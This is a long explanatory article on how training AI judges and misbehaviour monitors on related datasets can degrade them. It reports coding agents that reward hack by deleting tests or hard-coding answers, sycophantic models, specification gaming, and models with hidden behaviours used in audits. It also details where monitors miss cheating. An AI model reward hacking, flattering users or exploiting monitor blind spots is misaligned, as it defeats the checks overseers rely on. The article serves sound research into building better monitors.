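# When extra training on related tasks makes an AI judge or monitor worse

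## What judges and monitors learn, and what it means for extra training to harm them

Negative transfer is a loss of performance on one machine learning task caused by training on data from another. It is a practical concern for people who build models to check other models. AI systems now produce far more text, code and recorded actions than people can read, so developers use other AI models for much of the grading and monitoring. These models need training too, but examples of the exact fault they must catch are usually scarce, so developers add labelled data from related tasks. This often helps but sometimes does harm, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured in models that monitor for misbehaviour.

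### Models that check other models

A coding agent, a language model that writes files, runs tests and revises its work, might receive a program with a bug and a test that exposes it. The agent can fix the bug, or it can delete the test, which earns a passing grade but leaves the bug in place. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task, such as hard-coding the expected answers or replacing a verification function with one that always passes.

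A judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using such judges to evaluate chatbots. A pairwise judge takes a task and two candidate programs and names the better one, for example "program 2". A pointwise judge takes a task and one program and returns a verdict or a score, such as 4 out of 5. Agent developers use pointwise judges as gates, so each step must pass before the next begins.

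A reward model also takes a task and one response and returns a number, say 1.7, but developers use the number to train another model or to select among its outputs. Its training data usually come in pairs. For each pair, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, minimise the standard Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

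Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the response that the annotator preferred, $y^{-}$ the other response, $r$ the model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same loss, so training constrains the difference between the two scores but not their overall level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the loss provides information about which response should score higher, but no direct information about whether either response is good.

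A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. For example, it might label the chat message "How do I get into my neighbour's phone?" as "unsafe". Some schemes also have a middle label. *DT-Guard* (2026), for instance, uses "borderline" for ambiguous content.

A monitor reads an AI system's outputs or action records and flags misbehaviour. It might take the coding task and the agent's whole transcript, including the command that removed the test file, and return the label "misbehaviour" or a suspicion score of 0.9.

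A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total while the agent is writing the deletion command signals cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes one such score per token and averages the eight highest, so that hundreds of ordinary tokens don't dilute the signal from a short incriminating passage.

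The terms overlap because "monitor" describes a job that either a language model or a probe can do. Both learn in much the same way. Training adjusts their parameters until the outputs match the labels on the examples. The builder's intention affects this process only through those examples. If some other pattern predicts the labels as well as cheating does, the monitor is just as likely to learn that pattern.

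### A cheating monitor and three datasets on offer

Suppose a team wants a monitor that reads one finished transcript from a coding agent and flags cheating. That judgement is the target task. The team has 2,000 labelled transcripts. Before collecting them, it had to choose a label policy, the rule annotators use to decide what counts as a positive case.

If the agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, the deletion gains nothing, and it is not obvious whether to count it as cheating. Jiang and colleagues label their transcripts under two policies. Their behaviour policy marks every attempted shortcut as positive, including this one. Their outcome policy also requires that the visible tests pass while hidden tests fail, so it treats the deletion as harmless. *SimHack* (2026), which studies coding environments with deliberate loopholes, counts failed attempts, like the behaviour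 policy, and even counts tampering by an agent whose code turns out to be correct. It does not count an honest, partly correct algorithm that happens to pass the example tests. The team in the example decides to flag all attempts, whether or not they succeed.

More transcripts of this sort are hard to get. Agents in the setting that Jiang and colleagues studied seldom cheat unprompted, so the researchers had to write prompts that permit shortcuts to collect enough examples. Preference data for reward models is also scarce, which *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) attributes to the time and labour that human comparisons take. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) names annotation expense and privacy as the common obstacles to collecting data in machine learning generally.

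Three larger collections are readily available, and a builder could use any of them as auxiliary data, meaning training data from a related task or another source, added to help with the target task.

The largest set, from *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), contains more than 350,000 pairs of programs, with one program in each pair marked as preferred. The preferences concern correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, but not whether the code's author cheated.

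Another consists of insecure-code labels, which mark programs written for the same task as secure or vulnerable. Yang and colleagues reuse such data, along with responses to harmful chat requests, for a misbehaviour monitor.

The last consists of chat-safety labels, which mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. There are many public datasets, but their categories differ. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine of them, including BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, by relabeling their examples under one scheme of fifteen categories.

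There is a good reason to borrow data from related tasks. A monitor that detects cheating must follow code and understand what a test checks, and 2,000 transcripts give it little practice in either. Code preferences and security labels provide much more. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (2023) states the general premise that pooling several tasks increases the data available for each. The simplest way to pool is joint training, in which one model learns from a mix of target and auxiliary data.

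### Misses, false alarms and thresholds on 100 cases

The team needs a measure of error to find out whether the extra training helped. Suppose it tests a monitor on 100 fresh transcripts, 20 with cheating and 80 without, and the monitor gives each a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Score | Cheating transcripts | Honest transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 12 |
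| 0.1 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

The decision threshold is the score above which the monitor flags a transcript. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags everything in the top two rows, which hold 16 cheating transcripts and 8 honest ones. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that it fails to flag, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the false alarm rate to 2.5% but increases the miss rate to 50%. Lowering it to 0.3 cuts the miss rate to 5% but increases the false alarm rate to 25%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates, since a monitor that never flags anything is right on 80 of these 100 transcripts.

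AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad cases from harmless ones, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The cheating transcript scores higher in 1,392 of them and ties in 152, so the AUROC is (1,392 + 76) / 1,600, or about 0.92. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

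Halving every score keeps the transcripts in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But no score now exceeds 0.5, and a monitor with its threshold there misses every cheat. A monitor with a good AUROC can therefore be useless if nobody has moved the threshold.

The choice of cases to pair also matters. Quan and colleagues point out that when several sources are pooled, a detector can raise its AUROC by separating the easy positives of one source from the easy negatives of another. Jiang and colleagues guard against a similar effect by comparing only transcripts an agent produced for the same programming problem, then averaging over problems.

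### Negative transfer as a difference between two models

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the loose idea of harmful data into a subtraction:

$$\text{gap} = E(\text{target} + \text{auxiliary}) - E(\text{target only})$$

$E$ is a model's error on the target task after training on the data in brackets. The second term is the error of the target-only model, which starts from the same base model and trains only on the target data. A positive gap is negative transfer. If the team's target-only monitor gets 12 of 100 test transcripts wrong and the monitor also trained on insecure-code labels gets 15 wrong, the gap is 3 percentage points, and the extra labels did harm.

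Wang and colleagues insist on holding the training method fixed, because otherwise a difference in method can be mistaken for an effect of the data. For a fine-tuned language model, this means using the same base model and the same tuning effort. If a builder tries twenty learning rates for the mixture and one for the target-only model, the comparison mostly measures the benefit of the extra search. Both models should also train on the whole target set. If the builder instead caps the total number of examples, each borrowed example replaces a cheating transcript, and a higher error may come from the missing transcripts.

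Whether extra training counts as harmful depends on which errors the team measures. Borrowed data that make a monitor more suspicious of everything will lower the miss rate and raise the false alarm rate, so the transfer is positive by one measure and negative by the other. The result also depends on the amount of target data. Without labelled transcripts to train on, the baseline is so weak that almost any related data will beat it, but Wang and colleagues argue that even a slightly different source could hurt when labelled transcripts are abundant. Transfer can also differ by direction. *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) treats helpfulness as positive or negative for each ordered pair of tasks, so a finding that cheating transcripts improve a security classifier would not settle whether security labels help or hurt a cheating monitor.

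Auxiliary data can also fail to help without doing any damage. If the team adds chat-safety labels and the error stays at 12 in 100, what the model learned from chat did not generalise to coding transcripts, and the team has wasted some computing time. A bad score on the target task after training on auxiliary data alone does not show that the data were harmful, though a builder can easily conclude that it does. The builder needs to compare that score with the score of a model that wasn't trained on those data, which is the untouched base model if there are no target examples to train on. Measuring the difference also requires labelled target cases for testing.

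Forgetting happens when a later stage of training damages what the model learned in an earlier one. If the team trains a monitor first on cheating transcripts and then on chat-safety labels, the second stage changes the same parameters without any cheating examples to preserve what the first stage taught. The team can detect the loss by testing the monitor before and after the second stage, and the natural remedy is to mix cheating transcripts back in. Joint training has no such later stage, so a positive gap there needs another explanation. Fine-tuning may also erode base-model abilities that its data do not cover, but this can happen to the target-only model too.

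Ordinary label noise is harder to separate from negative transfer because it can be one of its causes. Zhang and colleagues list noisy source data among the contributing factors. A label is ordinary noise if it is wrong by its own dataset's policy. For example, an annotator who marks a secure program as insecure has made a mistake that careful relabelling would remove. An annotator who marks an honest but vulnerable program as insecure is correct, but if the team then reads "insecure" as "cheating", the label is wrong for its purpose, and checking it against the original instructions will not correct it. Noise in the target transcripts is a separate matter, since both models learn from those.

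### Four ways the borrowed data could go wrong

The most likely problem with the code preferences is their format. They teach the model to rank two programs, whereas the monitor sees one transcript and must decide whether it crosses a line. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as one model having to serve two optima. The insecure-code labels could do harm through their meaning, since a monitor that learns "vulnerable" as a kind of "bad" may flag careless but honest work as cheating. The chat-safety labels could teach the monitor to judge an example by its source. If most chat examples are harmless and half of the coding transcripts contain cheating, then file names and test output alone predict a positive label, and the monitor may score every coding agent as more suspicious. Any of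 the three can also make the existing threshold unsuitable. A mixture with a smaller share of positive cases may push all the scores down, as in the halved table, and a threshold that suited the target-only model will then miss cheats that the new model still ranks above honest work.

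## Running the comparisons that show whether auxiliary data helps or hurts

To find out whether insecure-code labels will improve its cheating monitor, the team has to train models with and without the labels and compare the models on fresh transcripts, because it can't tell from reading the labels. Suppose it wants to add 6,000 insecure-code labels to its 2,000 cheating transcripts. It can learn most of what it needs to know by training five models from the same base model.

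### Five models to compare

| Model | Cheating transcripts | Insecure-code labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0 | 0 |
| Target-only | 2,000 | 0 |
| Auxiliary-only | 0 | 6,000 |
| Full mixture | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Small mixture | 500 | 1,500 |

The team should decide by comparing the error of the model trained on the full mixture with that of the target-only model. If the full-mixture model does worse, the team should leave out the auxiliary labels or change how it uses them, and it can use the other models to find out why.

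Comparing the base model with the target-only model shows whether training on the target transcripts improved the monitor. If 2,000 transcripts bring no improvement, the labels or training settings are probably at fault, and the team should fix those before judging whether the auxiliary data helps or hurts.

Comparing the auxiliary-only model with the base model shows whether security labels improve cheating detection by themselves. Even if they don't, they may still help in the full mixture, where the transcripts can stop the monitor from treating insecure code as cheating while the labels give it practice in reading code. Comparing the auxiliary-only model with the full mixture shows how much the transcripts add to the labels, which helps the team decide whether to pay for more transcripts.

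The small mixture controls for the amount of training. One pass over the full mixture takes four times as many steps as one pass over the transcripts, so the model trained on the full mixture could do better or worse because it trained for longer. The small mixture keeps the same proportions but has only 2,000 examples, as many as the target-only model trains on. A model trained on it will often do worse than the target-only model because it sees 1,500 fewer transcripts, but if it does about as well, the auxiliary labels can stand in for most of the transcripts. Comparing the small mixture with the full one shows the effect of adding data in the same proportions. The team can also train a target-only model for four passes over the transcripts to check the effect of training length alone.

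All five need the same test transcripts, which should come from the agents the monitor will watch. All five also need a separate validation set for choosing the learning rate and when to stop training. A leave-one-dataset-out test instead measures how well the monitor handles data from a source it wasn't trained on.

### Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose the test set includes 500 transcripts with cheating. The target-only monitor misses 50 of them (10%) and the full-mixture monitor misses 70 (14%). If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

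$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{500} + \frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or about 2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so it runs from roughly 0 to 8 points. The labels may have nearly doubled the misses or changed almost nothing.

The team can get a more precise comparison by pairing the results, because both monitors read the same 500 transcripts and will tend to miss the same difficult ones. Say they both miss 40, the target-only monitor alone misses 10, and the full-mixture monitor alone misses 30. Only the 40 transcripts on which they disagree help to rank them, and those split 30 to 10 in favor of the target-only monitor. If the monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would come up about once in 450 tries (this calculation is McNemar's test). The paired standard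 error is about 1.25 points, so the same 4-point rise is more than three standard errors from zero.

How much the standard error falls depends on how many misses the two monitors share. If their misses were unrelated, they would share only about 7, and the standard error would go back up to 2 points. The team therefore needs to store each monitor's verdict on every transcript, since it can't work out the number of shared misses from the two totals.

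Even the paired calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent. If the test set has ten transcripts for each programming problem, a monitor's error about one problem may cause it to miss several at once, and the interval will be too narrow. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) addresses the same issue for a judge that scores several chatbot answers to each prompt. It draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats this 1,000 times to get an interval. The team could do the same with whole programming problems.

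Statistics on the test set can't account for randomness in training. A paired test compares two particular models, but retraining either one with another random seed would change the order of the examples, and often the starting weights too, and the new model would miss somewhat different transcripts. In one comparison, Siboni and Rostami trained on the same mixture twice with the same seed and still got accuracies 1.69 points apart. The order of the examples can matter much more. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of data in consecutive blocks, reversing the order of the blocks changed its accuracy on a third task by 9.55 points. Shuffling the examples avoids such extreme orders, but the result is a good reason to shuffle every mixture in the same way.

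The team should train each model with several seeds, use the same seeds for every mixture, and compare the mixtures seed by seed. Three seeds will show whether an effect survives retraining but won't measure its size precisely. The largest gain that Siboni and Rostami report, 13.76 points, is an average over three seeds, and its 95% interval runs from 3.78 to 23.73.

The team should also choose beforehand which difference will decide whether the auxiliary data helps or hurts. Three auxiliary datasets and two error rates give six comparisons. If none of the datasets had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test would still be about one in four.

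### What happened to specification gaming in AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang and colleagues published an experiment in January 2026 that is close to the team's situation. Their benchmark, AutoMonitor-Bench, has 3,010 test items in pairs, with one misbehaving and one benign solution to each task. Its three categories are safety and permission violations, sycophancy, and specification gaming.

The safety category includes insecure programs and replies to harmful requests. For sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a cue favouring a wrong answer, such as a user claiming to be certain of it, and kept the cases where the model switched. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored, which makes it the category closest to the team's cheating transcripts. The researchers elicited it by putting hints in the prompts, for example that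 the system accepts the model's own report on whether the tests passed. Two reviewers had to agree before a response counted as gaming.

The training set is much larger, with 153,581 samples, but it covers only two of the categories and has no samples of specification gaming. About 42,500 samples concern safety violations, 23,023 of them in code, and about 111,000 concern sycophancy. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether examples of misbehaviour that are easy to collect could teach a monitor to catch kinds whose examples are hard to collect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on each of five subsets and on the full set. Each time, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and kept the base model fixed.

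The table gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate of each monitor on two of the six test sets.

| Training data | Safety violations in code | Specification gaming in code |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.35 |
| Safety violations in code | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.86 / 0.06 |
| Safety violations in question answering | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.11 |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 0.21 / 0.67 | 0.07 / 0.89 |
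| Sycophancy in reasoning, answers without thinking traces | 0.61 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.27 |
| Sycophancy in reasoning, answers with thinking traces | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.29 / 0.79 |
| Everything | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.70 / 0.07 |

Training on code safety violations cut the monitor's miss rate in that category from 59% to 0% and its false alarm rate from 29% to 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming cases in code, compared with 49% for the base model. Perhaps it had learned to look for vulnerabilities, which a program that hard-codes the expected answers may not contain. Yang and colleagues call the result negative transfer and a sign of distributional bias, but they did not test what the monitor was relying on.

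Sycophancy data from question answering had the opposite effect. The monitor trained with this data missed at most 21% of the misbehaviour on any test set, but its false alarm rates ranged from 64% to 93%. On specification gaming in code, it flagged 93% of the bad solutions and 89% of the good ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

The monitor trained on all 153,581 samples missed 70% of the specification gaming in code, compared with 49% for the base model, but its false alarm rate was 7% instead of 35%. Half the test items are benign, so the overall error is the average of the two rates, and it fell from 42% to about 38%. The miss rate alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the extra data made the monitor worse. The trained monitor flagged items much less often, and a shifted decision threshold may explain a good part of the extra misses. The published results can't settle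 this because the monitors return only yes or no, without the scores needed to compute an AUROC.

The monitor trained on code safety violations looks a little worse by the same measure, with overall error rising from 42% to 46%. This test set has 298 items, about 149 of each kind. If the runs are treated as independent, that rise is only about one standard error, while the rise in misses from 49% to 86% is about seven. This is strong evidence that the training made the monitor miss more cheating, but weak evidence that it made the monitor worse at telling cheating from honest work.

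Yang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters. The base model missed 43% of the specification gaming in code. The miss rate rose to 90% after training on code safety violations and to 78% after training on all the data. False alarms again fell, from 47% to about 1% with either training set, and the monitor trained on all the data again had a lower overall error than the base model, 39% against 45%. The high false-alarm rates from training on sycophancy data were less consistent in the larger model, ranging from 18% to 79% across the test sets.

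### The baselines that are missing

Every figure above for specification gaming compares a monitor fine-tuned only on auxiliary data with the untrained base model. There is no target-only model for this category because there were no examples of specification gaming to train on. For a builder who also has no such examples, the extra misses are a real drawback. But the team in the example has 2,000 transcripts, and these figures don't show what would happen if it mixed code safety labels with them.

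For categories in the training data, the results include a comparison between target-only training, where the monitor is trained on a single category, and joint training, where it is trained on everything. On safety violations, the other data made almost no difference. Misses stayed at 0.00 in code and went from 0.13 to 0.12 in question answering, while false alarms changed by one point in each case. On sycophancy in question answering, joint training raised misses from 0.05 to 0.17 but cut false alarms from 0.66 to 0.16, which most users would consider a good trade-off.

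Sycophancy in reasoning tasks is harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues split its training data into answers with and without thinking traces and trained on each part separately. The 4B monitor trained only on answers without traces had a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 4% each, while the one trained on everything had a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 25%. A different threshold can't explain this, since both rates got worse. This would be the clearest case of negative transfer in the experiment if it had also appeared in the 8B model, but there the monitor trained only on answers without traces missed 64% of cases and the one trained on everything missed 28%.

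The experiment trained each monitor only once, always from the same fixed seed, so it can't show whether the reversal comes from model size or from luck. It also didn't test a small mixture. The full training set is nearly seven times as large as the code safety subset, and each monitor made one pass over its data, so the monitors trained on the full set differed in both what they were trained on and how long they were trained.

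### Estimating the effect of each source from a sample of mixtures

Seven datasets can be combined in 127 ways, so trying every combination with three seeds would take 381 training runs. In a September 2026 study, Siboni and Rostami instead train on a sample of the combinations and use the results to estimate how much each dataset helps or hurts.

Their tasks are eight types of question and answer, such as definitions, multi-hop questions (which need two pieces of evidence) and critiques of a study's methods. They used GPT-5-mini to generate all of them from the same 110 neuroscience papers, so that the types would differ mainly in what they ask. Each training run gets exactly 6,000 examples, divided equally among the sources in the mixture, and none from the target task. The researchers then fit a linear regression for each target $T$:

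$$\text{accuracy}_T = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \text{error}$$

Here $z_S$ is 1 if source $S$ is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't, and $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the estimated effect of including it. The prediction for a mixture of definitions and critiques is $\mu_T$ plus the coefficients for those two sources.

Since the total number of examples is fixed, adding a source leaves fewer examples from the others. The researchers also can't separate a general benefit of having more sources from the average effect of a source, so they subtract the average coefficient from each one. The result is the change in accuracy when a source replaces an average source, which can be positive or negative. The transfer map is the table of these changes for every source and target.

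In the map for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, definitions have an effect of +5.27 points on multi-hop questions (interval 3.55 to 6.84), while multi-hop questions have an effect of −1.24 points on definitions (interval −1.68 to −0.75). Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture also lowers accuracy on definitions in absolute terms, by 1.92 points. Three of the 28 task pairs have effects with clearly opposite signs in the two directions on this model, and four do on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

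Help between tasks can be one-way over a full training run, although it is mutual for a single small step of plain gradient descent. Such a step on task A changes the loss on task B in proportion to the dot product of the two tasks' gradients, which stays the same if the tasks are swapped. But a training run consists of hundreds of steps, and a model trained on definitions ends up far in parameter space from one trained on multi-hop questions. The tasks also require different things. Definitions may supply terms that a multi-hop answer uses, while practice at combining evidence may do little to help a model explain one term in a set form. That is a guess about this pair, and Siboni and Rostami leave open what makes one task interfere with another.

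The selected mixture includes every source whose coefficient is positive before the average is subtracted. The predicted gains over training on all seven sources were recorded before the models were trained to test them. In eight test cases, the predictions were off by 2.31 points on average, compared with 6.20 for predicting no change. Six of the eight selected mixtures beat training on all seven sources, by up to 13.76 points. The other two did slightly worse, by margins that chance could explain. On the 32B Qwen model, accuracy on multi-hop questions was 22% with all seven sources and 34% with the selected four.

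Most of the gain came from dropping one bad source. Critiques were the worst source for multi-hop questions on both models, nearly 10 points below an average one. Selecting the same number of sources by how closely their text resembled the target still let the most harmful one into the mixture in four of the eight cases. Insecure-code labels closely resemble cheating transcripts, but the team shouldn't take that resemblance as evidence that the labels will help.

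The method takes little compute. On the 32B model, a sample of 24 runs took about 22 GPU-hours and recovered 96% of the benefit of the full set. Maps fitted at five model sizes, from 0.6B to 32B, largely agreed. The map from a second corpus, of abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, agreed much less, though that corpus also had far fewer training and test items. Training on the selection for one target lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 2.4 points compared with training on everything.

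A builder of monitors can use this method but shouldn't rely on the numbers. In the target tasks, the model writes answers to questions rather than judging anything, and a scoring rule compares the longer answers with a reference answer. Two monitoring datasets can also use different definitions of cheating, a conflict that can't arise between two types of question about the same paper. The training mixtures contain no target examples, so the 13.76-point gain is over a poor choice of auxiliary data, not over a model trained only on the target task. The team could add its 2,000 transcripts to every run and fit the same regression separately to the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

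### Testing the judge inside the system that uses it

A statistically sound comparison can still measure the wrong thing. Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge for best-of-4 selection, in which a system generates four answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Over 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But the judge's picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect selection would have. If a random pick averages 0.74 and the best answer 0.90, this judge's picks would average about 0.77.

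The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that can identify those prompts will agree with the reference scores even if it can't tell which of the four answers is best. Within a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also gave equal scores to about two thirds of the pairs of answers, so many of its choices were random. Auxiliary data that only helped a judge identify difficult prompts would raise its correlation without improving its selections. For a judge used to select answers, the team should compute the transfer gap on the quality of the selected answers.

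The effect is even harder to predict when another model decides what to do with the scores. In June 2026, a researcher gave a small judge to an auditing agent, an AI system that questions another model to find out what is wrong with it. The audits used AuditBench, a set of Llama 3.3 70B models that Anthropic researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. The judge was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model first trained on insecure-code examples. That training didn't seem to carry over to the audits, so the researcher trained the judge further on 413 short transcripts from models with four of the hidden behaviours. The judge then achieved an AUROC of 0.77 when predicting whether a hidden behaviour had appeared in held-out transcripts.

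In an early round of audits, the agent succeeded 60% of the time when instructed to use the judge from the start, compared with 48% without the judge. The overall advantage disappeared when the researcher ran more audits, 25 for each of five behaviours. The judge significantly improved detection of reward wireheading, in which a model pursues reward instead of the task, but significantly reduced detection of a secret loyalty. Both behaviours were among the four in the judge's training data, but the agent had been struggling with the first and was already good at finding the second.

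The way the agent used the judge may explain this. When it was free to choose, 98% of its calls to the judge were about the answer it had just obtained while testing its own theory. So it mostly used the judge to confirm or reject an idea it already had, and a wrong score could lead it to abandon a correct one.

The samples are too small to support much more than this. For two other behaviours, the agent succeeded in about 32% of audits without the judge. With the judge, the rate rose by 16 points for one, which was in the training data, and fell by 16 points for the other, which wasn't. With 25 audits in each condition, 16 points is four audits, and the standard error of each difference is about 12 to 14 points. The researcher also picked the first five behaviours partly because the judge seemed to make a difference there, which tends to exaggerate effects. Every comparison was between an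 agent with the judge and one without it, so to find out whether the insecure-code examples helped or hurt, the researcher would have to repeat the audits with a judge trained on the 413 transcripts alone.

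## Training on scoring and comparison formats together

The code preferences, the largest collection the team could borrow, consist of ranked pairs of programs, but the monitor has to judge one transcript at a time.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose four programs attempt the same task. A and B are honest, but B is slow. C and D both hard-code the expected answers, and D is also badly written. An annotator who compares them on general quality prefers A to B and C to D. A judge could learn to score the four programs 4, 3, 2 and 1, which fits both preferences, and a threshold of 2.5 would then separate the honest programs from the hard-coded ones. But scores of 4, 3, 4 and 3 fit both preferences equally well, and with those scores no threshold separates the two groups.

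Labels on single programs would rule out the second set of scores, which is a reason to train on both formats. But the two kinds of labels can conflict. Suppose the annotator also compares B with C and prefers C because it runs faster. Pairwise training then pushes C's score above B's, while pointwise training pushes it below. Even where the labels agree, training on one format can interfere with the other because both use the same parameters. A model may get good at comparisons by looking for differences between two texts, which doesn't help when there is only one text to read.

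Builders still have good reasons to want comparisons. Preference rankings are much easier to obtain than scores for single responses, as Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *J1*. Language models are also better at comparing responses than at scoring them one at a time. *MENLO* (2025) tested language models as judges of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, without training them for the task. Showing a judge two responses side by side instead of one at a time raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every class equally, by up to 12.4%. Adding worked examples to the single-response prompt closed only part of the gap.

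### Joint training and weight merging in Prometheus 2

In *PROMETHEUS 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear case of interference between the formats. They wanted one open model that could both score and compare responses. They started with 100,000 chatbot responses, five to each of 20,000 instructions, and a score from 1 to 5 for each response. To get comparisons, they paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 200,000 pairs.

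They then fine-tuned two models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, on each dataset alone and on both together. They also tried weight merging, which trains a separate model on each format and averages their parameters. In the table, scoring is the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and comparison is the average agreement with human preferences on three other benchmarks.

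| Training | Mistral, scoring | Mistral, comparison | Mixtral, scoring | Mixtral, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scoring only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparison only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Weight merging | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Adding comparisons to the scoring data made both models worse at scoring, but adding scores to the comparison data changed comparison accuracy by less than half a point. This is bad news for the team, because its monitor does scoring.

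The evidence of a decline is better for Mistral than for Mixtral. Joint training lowered Mistral's correlation on two of the three scoring benchmarks. Mixtral's whole decline came from MT-Bench, where the correlation fell from 0.664 to 0.560, while the other two benchmarks rose slightly. MT-Bench has only 320 responses here, and this drop is about two standard errors if the responses are independent. They aren't fully independent, because four chatbots answered the same 80 prompts.

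Weight merging beat both scoring-only and joint training. One figure in the merged Mistral model's average is doubtful, because the model's correlation on the FLASK benchmark is 0.659 in the paper's comparison of training methods but 0.617 in its main results. Using the lower figure would reduce the average from 0.624 to about 0.610 and leave the order of the methods unchanged.

### How weight merging works

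If $\theta_d$ is the parameter vector of the scoring model and $\theta_p$ that of the comparison model, simple merging takes a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a parameter that equals 0.30 in one model and 0.10 in the other becomes 0.20. The merged model takes no more compute to run than either original. Both originals start from the same base model, and if fine-tuning changes their parameters only slightly, their outputs change roughly in proportion, so averaging the parameters does about the same as averaging the two models' predictions.

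Kim and colleagues found that scoring was best at $\alpha = 0.5$ and comparison at $\alpha = 0.3$. The results in the table are for a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops some of each model's changes from the base and scales up the rest before averaging. They chose it from six variants by its results on the test benchmarks, which slightly inflates the merged model's reported performance. But plain averaging also beat joint training on Mistral, by about 0.09 on each of the two scoring benchmarks where the figures are comparable.

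A builder who combines LoRA adapters has to be careful about what to average. An adapter stores each update to the base model as two small matrices that are multiplied together, and Zangooei and colleagues show that averaging the matrices gives a different result from averaging their products. With single numbers in place of matrices, adapters storing 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 make updates of 1 and 9, which average to 5. Averaging the factors first gives 2 × 2, or 4.

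Averaging any two models might reduce random error, so Kim and colleagues tested whether this explained their result. They trained pairs of Mistral models on the same format with different random seeds and merged each pair. The merged scoring models reached a correlation of 0.517, against 0.539 for a single model. The merged comparison models reached 72.2% accuracy, against 72.6% for a single model. Only merging across formats helped, so the benefit didn't come simply from averaging models trained with different seeds. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully explain it. Their best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough for one merged model to do both, but different enough to interfere with each other during joint training.

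### Why the shape of the two losses matters

Zangooei and colleagues give an analysis of when joint training should beat merging and when it should lose. It starts from the loss that joint training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = w\,L_{\text{point}}(\theta) + (1-w)\,L_{\text{pair}}(\theta)$$

Here $w$ is the pointwise share of the training examples. The analysis then approximates each loss by a quadratic bowl. The bottom of each bowl is the best setting for that format alone, $\theta^*_{\text{point}}$ or $\theta^*_{\text{pair}}$. The curvature, $H_{\text{point}}$ or $H_{\text{pair}}$, measures how steeply the loss rises away from the bottom. With many parameters, each $H$ is a matrix, since a loss can be steep in one direction and flat in another. Setting the gradient of the joint loss to zero gives its minimum:

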